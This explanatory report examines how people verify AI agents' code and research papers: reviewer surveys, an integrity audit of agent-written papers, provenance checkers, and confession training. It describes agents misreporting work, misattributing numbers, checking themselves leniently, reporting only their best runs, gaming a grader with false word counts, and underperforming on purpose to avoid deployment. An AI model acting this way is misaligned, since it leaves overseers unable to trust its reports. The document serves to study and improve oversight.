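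A reviewer would learn more from the commands the agent ran, the inputs it used and the output it got. In one of the study's examples, an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Its first attempt failed to compile, so it corrected the faulty step and compiled the proof again. A reviewer who sees that output has good reason to accept the result, provided the agent hasn't changed the theorem. If the output shows only that a file exists, she knows she still has to test its contents.

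### What reviewers accept as evidence

Reviewers say they already treat tests of AI-written code with caution. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI, including what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it.

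| | Written by a person | Written mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

When checking complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect the tests for AI-written code, compared with 52.1% for code written by people. They use the tests to investigate the AI's change but are less willing to rely on passing tests when deciding whether to approve it. That is sensible if the agent also wrote the tests, since it can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. For example, if a discount should apply to orders of $100 or more, an agent may write code that applies it only above $100,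 and a test that expects no discount at exactly $100. The faulty code would then pass the test.

The respondents also put less weight on descriptions. They ranked eight review activities by time spent, and understanding a change's purpose from its description fell from an average rank of 2.98 for people's code to 4.01 for AI-written code. Running the code moved up from 5.98 to 4.91. This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers had learned that a fluent description takes little effort to produce. But ranks show only the order of activities, and the survey didn't measure how long reviews took.

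When asked what should come with an AI-written code change, 47.7% of respondents chose a clear statement of its purpose and constraints, and 37.7% chose a minimal reproduction of the problem or a test written first. A summary of which parts were AI-generated and which were edited by hand was chosen by 35.6%, and 33.9% wanted someone to state that they could explain and maintain the change. Reviewers can use these last two items to find out whom to ask about a problem, but not to confirm that the code works.

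People may not behave as they say they do in a survey. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but more complex code made them more likely to accept a wrong change.

### Who does the extra work

If an agent provides poor evidence, someone else has to find out whether the change is safe. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that appears to use the same survey, calls missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to make up for them. One respondent complained of submissions where "it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

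Reviewers try to pass this work back to the submitter. Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written request, 66.5% of respondents want the automated tests to pass and 56.9% want a clear description. Few reviewers would approve a change because of its description, but vague, generic descriptions are the most common reason to postpone or skip a review, chosen by 64.9%.

Passing tests reassure reviewers less when AI wrote the change than when a person did. Of the eight kinds of change in the survey, the gap was widest for refactors, which reorganize code without altering what it does. If the automated tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a person's refactor without further explanation, but only 19.7% said the same of one generated by AI. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI came second and was worded slightly differently.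 Still, reviewers' caution is reasonable, because tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

Respondents also proposed asking agents for evidence suited to the change. For a database change, one respondent wanted the database's plan for running the query, the size of the table used in the trial, and a note on how to undo the change. Such a list gives a reviewer specific things to check. An agent can more easily satisfy a general rule to "include tests" with tests that prove little.

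*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89% said they check whether AI comments on the requests they review are valid. Using AI this way may save time overall, but it gives reviewers a second model's account to check as well as the coding agent's.

### Review at a firm that doubled its output

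*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year, with the help of AI. Records like these can show what happens to checking when the number of changes grows quickly, which surveys can't.

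Output per active developer had about doubled by the tenth month. By then the company labelled around 90% of its requests as AI-written, and the median request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. There were 3.1 times as many requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
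|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that people gave each change less attention even as the changes got larger, though some may have read a change carefully before approving it without comment. The company kept up by moving much of its checking to other AI systems, and the data don't show that a full check by a person took less work.

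*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in comments in a wider study of pull requests from 224 organizations, mostly prominent AI developers. Reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell for both AI-written and other requests. AI-written requests were usually less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

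Lighter review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human reviewers may have been catching few serious errors, or automated reviewers may have caught most of the same ones. But a subtle error can survive for months without anyone undoing the change, and the study had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

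The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it had unlimited access to AI tools and users who would notice many kinds of failure. Research code often has no such users. If an error in an agent's analysis produces a plausible number, the program runs normally and nobody has a reason to undo the change.

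## Papers written by research agents, and where their numbers come from

Some agents deliver a complete research paper along with their code. Readers see the numbers in the paper's tables, but not the runs that produced them. Provenance is the record of which run, file or source a reported number came from. If a program could trace every number in an agent's paper to the right run, people could skip a slow part of checking, though they would still have to judge whether the experiments were any good.

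### An integrity audit of 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do research that nobody has done yet. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming papers. In one, the agent has to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. An AI model drafted the detailed grading questions, and the scientists corrected them.

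Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and handed in a new paper with its own code and logs. A valid submission had to pass an integrity audit, contain all the required files, and meet the scientist's standard.

The audit consisted of about 18 questions per submission, including whether:

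- the reported numbers trace to recorded outputs;
- the method described in the paper matches the code;
- the agent ran the experiments it describes;
- the agent kept the test data out of development.

A submission that failed one question failed the audit. The agents knew these rules from the start, because their instructions included them.

Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the audit. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 4. Only one of the 21 was also complete, and none of the 135 met the scientist's standard. Among the 114 that failed the audit, the paper did not match the code in 90, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only 2 presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

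The pass mark is very strict. An agent that satisfied each of 18 questions 90% of the time would pass the whole audit only 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸) if its failures were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 90% of the questions and passed on 4 of 15 problems. The six agents that never passed satisfied only 54% to 67% of the questions, and all their submissions would still have failed with a pass mark of 90%, so strictness doesn't explain their results.

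In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the runs included only one setting for each method. It then wrote a second program to check that all the runs had finished, and copied the list of runs from the launcher instead of from its plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found some form of lenient self-checking in 58.

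A single AI model, GPT-6 Astra, did all the auditing. It judged each submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed on a pass. Evaluation took about 28 minutes per submission, while producing a submission took more than 14 hours on average. Scientists read a sample of the papers to test the judge, and it agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. But Lee and colleagues didn't ask them to trace numbers to the logs, so this agreement doesn't show that the integrity verdicts are right. (In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by contrast, human experts judged two agent-written papers themselves and rejected both.)

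### What the failures consist of

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 540 of the judge's verdicts, four for each submission, and sorted the failures by type of question. Submissions failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those about whether numbers were traceable, and only 1% of those about hard-coded values. People often describe results like these as fabrication, meaning that the agents invented their data, but in typical cases the paper gave 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

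The verdicts come from one AI judge, so the team also examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, the annotators saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
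| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately overrepresented numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers come from the wrong source. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method, but that value came from a run of the old one. In another, the reported error was a standard deviation from a different experiment.

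The labels are fairly reliable. Two members of the team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94%, after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules. The main annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the old labels. Fifteen labels stayed the same and the other five all moved towards "wrong source", so the traceable count may be slightly too high.

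The sample covers only numbers. An agent can also describe an experiment it never ran and give no number for it, as paulgp's agent did in its log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is the typical integrity failure in this benchmark, but the hand labels support this only for numerical claims. The judge's most common complaint was that the paper and the code didn't match, which is a different fault from misattribution.

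### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In an invented example, a paper contains the sentence "On the test set, the new model has a mean error of 0.143." The agent's files contain these entries:

| Entry | Value | Rounds to 0.143? |
|---|---|---|
| new model, test set, mean error | 0.1718 | No |
| timer, seconds per step | 0.1432 | Yes |

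The correct error is 0.172, but a search of the agent's files accepts 0.143 because a timer happened to record that value. An agent's files may contain many thousands of numbers, so such coincidences are common. In the labelled samples, searching accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker also compares words. It collects the words around the number in the paper and the words that label each matching entry, and computes

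score = (shared words) / √(all different words × words around the number).

The invented sentence has six informative words: test, set, new, model, mean and error. The timer entry contains none of them, so its score is 0. The checker requires at least 0.12, so it leaves the number uncertified.

The checker then repeats the calculation with ten slightly different values, such as 0.141 and 0.145, as decoys to guard against chance matches. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than every decoy. If the files also held the new model's mean test error at 100 other settings, spread between 0.13 and 0.16, almost any number in that range would match an entry with the right words, and a match for 0.143 would mean very little. Some of the decoys would score as high as the reported number, so the checker would not certify it.

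The method can still fail, for example if the files also contain the entry "old model, test set, mean error", with the value 0.1427. That entry shares five of the sentence's six words, and the two together contain seven different words, so the score is 5 / √(7 × 6) = 0.77. No decoy matches anything, and the checker certifies the old model's error as the new model's. Because it compares only the words, it is most likely to miss mistakes where the right and wrong entries have nearly the same name.

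Even so, the checker worked well on real papers. Of the 85 numbers it certified, annotators judged 78 (92%) to be traceable. On submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until they had fixed the rules, the count was 27 of 29. Most of the protection against misattribution comes from comparing words. The decoys matter more for invented numbers, reducing the share of values known to be wrong that the checker would certify from 19% to 1.3%.

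The decoy results also weaken the finding about misattribution. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the files for decoy values, which are wrong by construction, they found a match for 88% of them. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and could be labelled "wrong source". The team says only a few of the matches came from unrelated lines such as timers, which suggests that many of the 47 are real mix-ups. But it gives no count, so the 81% doesn't establish that agents took four in five of these numbers from their own files.

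### How much tracing work a checker saves

The checker certified 23% of the numbers, so a reader who wants to trace every number still has to trace the other 77% by hand. She can't simply reject those, because an estimated 57% of them were traceable in the set that the team had kept aside, and 72% in the other set.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the checker in the same sample. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7, and all 19 had a wrong source.

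By the measure d − a, which is how much more often wrong work is flagged than right work, the AI verifier does better, at about 0.59 compared with 0.36. Whether it is the better choice depends on the harm that a wrong number does. Take a paper with 100 numbers, 70 of them traceable, which is close to the proportion in the set kept aside. Suppose that tracing a number by hand takes five minutes and never fails. If each method performs as it did in the study, the reader's options are roughly these:

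| Method | Numbers left to trace | Time | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace everything by hand | 100 | 8 h 20 min | 0 |
| Checker, then trace the rest | 77 | 6 h 25 min | 1 |
| AI verifier, then trace the rest | 22 | 1 h 50 min | 11 |
| Search for the value, then trace the rest | 4 | 20 min | 26 |

Compared with tracing every number by hand, the checker saves almost two hours but misses one wrong number. The AI verifier saves another four and a half hours but misses ten more, so it is the better choice only if each wrong number wastes less than about 27 minutes of somebody's time. If each one wastes more than about two hours, tracing everything by hand is better. The AI verifier's row is the least certain because its error rates come from a sample with too many easy numbers.

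She can also combine the two methods. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using the AI verifier only to sort the rest for human review. When the AI verifier labeled one of the uncertified numbers traceable, it was right 80% of the time, which isn't good enough for a final verdict.

How much work the checker saves also depends heavily on which agent wrote the paper. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in the other seven agents' papers. It therefore saves the most work on papers that probably needed the least checking. Astra's figure comes from only four papers, with 113 numbers in total. The checker failed to process 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too large.

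Most readers don't need every number in a paper, and the conclusion may depend on only a few. The official judge in effect made such a selection, since only two or three of its questions per submission were about whether numbers were traceable. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on those questions, failing 14%, but the checker certified only 14% of all the numbers in its papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that its headline numbers were right and many of the others were wrong, but they labelled too few of its numbers to confirm this. If this is true, someone who needs only the main result could trace a handful of numbers by hand in under an hour, but shouldn't then reuse the rest of the tables.

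### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results, so it may have favoured its own work. To test how much the verdicts depend on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 30 of the submissions with the same questions and instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30.

Both judges rated OpenAI's agents highest, Anthropic's next and the open-weight models lowest. The checker, which isn't a language model, also certified far more of the numbers in the OpenAI agents' papers than in any other agents' papers, so their high ranking probably isn't just favouritism by the judges. Claude was most lenient with Anthropic's agents, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

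The pass rate is much less certain than the ranking. Nobody asked human experts to settle the disagreements, so it isn't clear which judge is closer to the truth. We also can't simply double the 21 passes, because the 30 submissions were not a random sample. Each judge gave nearly the same answers when it repeated an audit, but this shows only that it is consistent. An AI judge that reads the paper may also be open to manipulation. Ding and colleagues point to manuscripts in which authors hid instructions to AI reviewers.

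### Traceable numbers that mislead

A number can come from the run that the paper describes and still mislead, because the agent chose which run to describe. This happened in InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen at the research organisation Epoch AI. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that fell outside the task's scope.

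Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and both average 80% accuracy, with random differences between runs that have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the agent runs the new method 20 times and reports the best run, it will report about 80.9% on average, because the largest of 20 normally distributed values lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The paper then reports an improvement of almost one percentage point when there is none. The number is in the logs and correctly labelled, so a provenance checker could certify it, and a reader who traced it by hand would find nothing wrong.

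In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, submissions failed only 5% of the questions about selective reporting. Selective reporting may have been rare, or the judge may have missed it. The hand labels can't show which, because a selectively reported number still counts as traceable.

An agent can also select among analyses instead of runs. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and told both to make only defensible choices. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both agents produced the evidence they were asked for. They were free to vary which people they included, which other factors they adjusted for, and how they constructed the depression score.

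| | Agent asked to find a link | Agent asked to find none |
|---|---|---|
| Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

The results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. The agent that found no link had a confidence interval that includes the other agent's estimate of −0.045, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out that effect. The effect is also tiny on a score that runs from 0 to 27. Still, somebody who saw only one of the two analyses couldn't tell, even by tracing its numbers, that its author had been looking for that answer.

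### Logs written for checking

The checker has to guess which entry a number refers to because agents' files aren't designed for checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. In 18 cases, a different entry had scored higher, often one with a vague label. They think agents should label results clearly and insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most misattribution, though they haven't tested it.

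Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that scientific agents keep logs that connect their claims to the files they are based on. A program could then compare a paper's numbers with the experiments. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that Yin and colleagues describe such a program but haven't built it.

In the example with the mean error, the log might record that run 17 tested the new model on the test set and gave 0.1718, and the paper's source might mark its number as coming from run 17. A program could then look up run 17 and find the mistake without comparing words or using decoys. If the log also had to include every run, a reader could see that the agent had run the new method 20 times and reported only one of those runs.

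It would be safer for the agent's harness to write this log automatically whenever the agent starts a run than to rely on the agent to keep it. Lee and colleagues asked for specific records, such as a plan with a timestamp from before the evaluation and a training log for each repetition, but 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records. An agent could also write a false entry that contains all the right words, and the checker would certify it.

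It seems feasible for research agents to log each experiment automatically. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) describe a framework in which an agent can work for many hours and record every experiment in a single report. Automatic checks after each experiment can, for example, run tests or update the report, and the same mechanism could write a log entry. Zimmer and colleagues still expect the researcher to review the work rigorously, decide which results deserve publication, and confirm that those results are new.

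### Reporting attempts to refute a claim

A complete log would show how many runs an agent made, but not which analyses it should have tried. Fa and Culjak propose a reporting standard to address this. If an agent helped produce a claim from existing data, the claim should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would look for other explanations, such as a confounding factor, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice in the analysis, and run the checks most likely to overturn the result. Journals would require a package that reviewers can run, and encourage reviewers to have their own agents try to refute the main claim.

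Fa and Culjak argue that researchers have always known they should try to refute their own results, but each extra check took time they could have spent writing the next paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort, they say, can produce the checks just as easily. POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, already does some of this. It designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail, and limits how often a false hypothesis passes. According to Fa and Culjak, it performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But it uses only existing databases, and they think many claims need a new experiment.

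An agent can report only the tests that its claim survived, as easily as it can report only favorable results. So the person who checks the work, or an agent working for her, should choose at least some of the tests. For the vitamin D claim, she could list the defensible ways to select people and adjust for other factors, have an agent run every combination, and see how many show a link. This would reveal that both agents had selected their results, but she would have to know enough epidemiology to write the list. Fa and Culjak haven't tested whether their standard would reduce the number of false claims or how much work it would create for reviewers.

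Some evidence suggests that reviewers find more flaws when they run the code. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study in which AI agents published 936 papers over 12 weeks. When the agents evaluated work from the text alone, they often overlooked errors in the code. AI reviewers elsewhere have similarly been misled by polished write-ups. One laboratory then set up a journal for the agents' papers, where running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed. Running code takes little human time once the package works, but it only repeats the analysis that the agent chose. Someone still has to think of the test that could prove that analysis wrong.

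## Training a model to confess its shortcuts

A reader can find an agent's shortcuts in a complete log only if she knows what to look for. The agent may already know about them, as the agents in InnovationEval did when they reported only their best runs. She could learn about the shortcuts far faster by asking the agent, if it answers honestly.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to answer that question honestly. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score, or reward, for an ordinary answer combines correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities. A model can sometimes raise its reward with a trick the grader misses, which researchers call reward hacking.

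### A second output with its own reward

After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession. This is a structured self-report with three parts:

- every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed;
- an analysis of whether the answer followed each one;
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.

A separate model, the judge, scores only the confession, checking whether the list of instructions is complete, whether the analysis is accurate and whether the model has mentioned its doubts. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats successfully keeps that reward and can earn another by admitting what it did. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to a tip line where people can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds.

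ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that OpenAI trained the model on confessions 25% of the time and on the ordinary task the rest of the time. The newsletter explains that the rewards for the confession and the task have to stay separate, because penalising a model for behaviour it confessed to would favour models that behave badly without confessing as much as models that behave well.

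In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model reasons that exact counts are hard and that it should approximate. It then writes the letter and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count is right. In its confession, it says that it followed the instruction about the letter's subject but not the one about sentence lengths, and that the first sentence doesn't seem to have 12 words.

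### Why honesty might be the easiest course

The judge is also a language model, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because honesty is the easier way to earn the reward. They imagine a programming task so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it earns more reward on average by tricking the grader. When the model then writes its confession, a false denial might also have a 50% chance of success. But if it confesses honestly, it can point to the exact line that defeats the test, which the judge can easily confirm. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, the model earns more reward on average by confessing than by lying.

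In general, let h be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession, and let l be the chance that it accepts a false denial. If both earn the same reward when accepted, honesty pays better only if

h > l.

An obvious trick easily meets this condition, but a subtle one may not. Suppose an agent has tuned its new method more carefully than the old one it is compared with, and a judge would notice this only 2% of the time, so l is 0.98. An honest confession has to explain the problem. If the judge misunderstands the explanation 5% of the time, h is 0.95, and denial earns more reward on average than confession.

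A developer could add a penalty for every omission that the judge catches. With these numbers, honesty again has the higher expected reward once the penalty is more than 1.5 times the ordinary reward, since 0.98 − 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.95. But if the judge catches only one omission in a thousand, the penalty has to be more than 49 times the reward. The incentive to confess is therefore weakest for the shortcuts that human readers are also least likely to spot.

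OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the grader was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to fool the grader by writing false word counts after its sentences, so the grader caught fewer and fewer bad answers. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure. The grader had trouble finding a wrong count by itself but could recognise one when the confession pointed it out.

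This is good evidence for the argument in cases where a confession is easy to check. It is weaker evidence of how much the confession reward contributed, because OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment without that reward. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic who has compared several studies of self-reports, doubts that the confessions would have got worse without it. He hasn't seen models become more inclined to hide their tricks as they learn to use them.

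When a confession offers no evidence that the judge can check, the judge has to tell from the text whether the model is lying. Lie detectors are not yet good at this. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on models' lies and found that on unfamiliar kinds of lies they barely beat models that had only been asked to look for lies. Detectors are also difficult to test. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, show that many of the models trained to lie for such tests may not believe that what they say is false, in which case there is no lie to detect.

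### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its 2025 models, to write confessions, then gave it tests designed to make it misbehave. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports 12 tests of whether the model followed instructions, resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and answered accurately. One test required a program that would take essentially no time to run, which is impossible, so the model could only fail or cheat.

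OpenAI sorts the results into four outcomes, according to whether the model complied with its instructions and whether it confessed to a violation. It reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across the tests. OpenAI defines this rate as the probability that the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess, so it depends on how often the model breaks instructions as well as how often it fails to confess afterwards. Quartz misread the figure as the share of violations that the model doesn't confess.

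Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds 44 in which the model broke an instruction and kept quiet. The rate is 4.4% in every row of this table:

| Violations in 1,000 tests | Confessed | Not confessed | Chance of silence after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 456 | 44 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 44% |
| 50 | 6 | 44 | 88% |

A model that broke its instructions in 44 of the 1,000 tests and never confessed would also score 4.4%. The tests were meant to provoke violations, so the truth is probably closer to the first row than to the last. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of the 12 tests, so it confessed to less than half in the remaining one.

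The same summary gives all four outcomes for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

(The four figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary doesn't account for the rest.) The model hallucinated and didn't confess 2.9% of the time. When it hallucinated, the chance that it didn't confess was 2.9 / 42.1, or about 6.9%, so here the second measure is more than twice the first.

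In the table, about 79% of the good answers came with a clean confession, one that admitted no hallucination, compared with 6.9% of the hallucinated ones. A clean confession therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is good by about 11.5. For the coding agents that Luo and colleagues studied, a clean result from the agent's own checks multiplied the odds by only 2.3. The tasks were very different, and a question about an obscure fact is much simpler than a research project. Still, this is an impressive result for a self-report that a reader might finish in a minute.

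The model also raised many false alarms, confessing to a hallucination after about 21% of its good answers. If a researcher fully checked every confession, more than a fifth of that work would go on answers with nothing wrong.

### When the model doesn't confess

OpenAI examined the violations the model had failed to confess and attributed almost all of them to honest confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring to someone who worries that the model is hiding things, but less so to a researcher who wants to know whether a result is right, because a wrong result does the same damage whether or not the agent knew it was wrong.

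A model can also admit what it did without admitting why. In one test that Barak and colleagues describe, the model learns that its developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. When Barak and colleagues read them, they found that in most of the apparent failures the model had admitted to submitting wrong answers but hadn't said that it did so to stay under the limit.

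An agent's reason for a research decision can matter as much as the decision itself. An agent might truthfully confess that it left 12 participants out of an analysis. A reader would draw a different conclusion if she also knew that the agent had first run the analysis with them and dropped them because of the result.

Barak and colleagues also note that a confession has a fixed form, so a model may answer everything on the form honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, has no fixed form and may reveal such problems. The researchers gave a monitoring model confessions in place of the chain of thought, or along with it. The monitor often did worse with confessions, though it sometimes did better. In many of these tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer,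 which is not what confessions are for.

### Did the training make the model more honest?

Marks compares OpenAI's method with two studies published a few weeks earlier, one of which he co-authored. He distinguishes two ways that training might produce honest reports. Developers can find situations where a model lies and train it to tell the truth there, hoping that it becomes more honest in general. Or they can create a special kind of output that they reward only for honesty, hoping that the model will be truthful in that output even if it lies elsewhere. OpenAI's confessions rely mainly on the second approach.

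*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which Marks co-wrote, tried both. The researchers trained models on prompts that encourage deception, paired with honest responses. One prompt tells a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults, and the model learns to admit this when a user asks. They then tested the effect of this training in five unrelated settings, three of which used models that they or others had trained to lie. One of these models had learned to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and deny knowing about them.

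The share of honest responses on these unfamiliar tests rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the prompt also encouraged honesty. That is a large gain, but even with the prompt, about a third of responses were dishonest. Training models to give a separate honest-only output did not clearly work, because they still sometimes lied in it and it did no better than general honesty training.

Marks also concludes that honesty training works only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied. He doubts that OpenAI's training included many such situations. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before any confession training. When Gabriel Wu of OpenAI checked that version at Marks's suggestion, he found no case in which it had deliberately left something out. If the model wasn't lying, the training can't have stopped it from lying, and Marks's best guess is that the training made the confessions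 more thorough.

OpenAI's later results fit this explanation. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, the training made little difference. ML Safety Newsletter describes the trained model as "much more likely" to confess, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's researchers make.

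Marks had also suspected that the model was only learning what the judge rewarded, but he dropped the idea after Wu explained that OpenAI measured the results with different judges, which looked for specific kinds of misbehaviour. Wu added, however, that the judge used in training seemed to give longer confessions higher scores, and a longer list of possible faults is more likely to include the real one. False confessions also became slightly more common on some tests. Reading longer confessions and checking false ones takes time, so more thorough confessions can save the reader less time than intended.

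When an agent has a reason to hide something, it matters whether training made its reports more honest or only more thorough, because OpenAI's tests mostly gave the model reasons to misbehave, not reasons to lie about it afterwards. Barak agrees that the tests were not chosen to provoke dishonest confessions. When an agent has no reason to hide anything, a reader may not care about the difference as long as the report is accurate.

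For many ordinary shortcuts, asking may be enough. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that coding agents not trained to confess admitted all 55 of their cheats when asked for a final report. But a model that admits its failures without being trained to may stop doing so after further training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that already tended to admit its failures. They trained it 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could be enough to change that share.

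A developer who measures only how well a model performs would not notice this. Feng and colleagues also trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question." When the training data had no rule for when to use it, the phrase appeared anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Rewarding confessions directly might make them similarly dependable, though Feng and colleagues didn't test that.

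### Admissions after long tasks

Research agents take many more steps than a model answering one question. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested whether a model trained to admit its faults in short exchanges also does so in tasks of 20 to 150 turns. The training data was 770 exchanges on school-level questions. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked.

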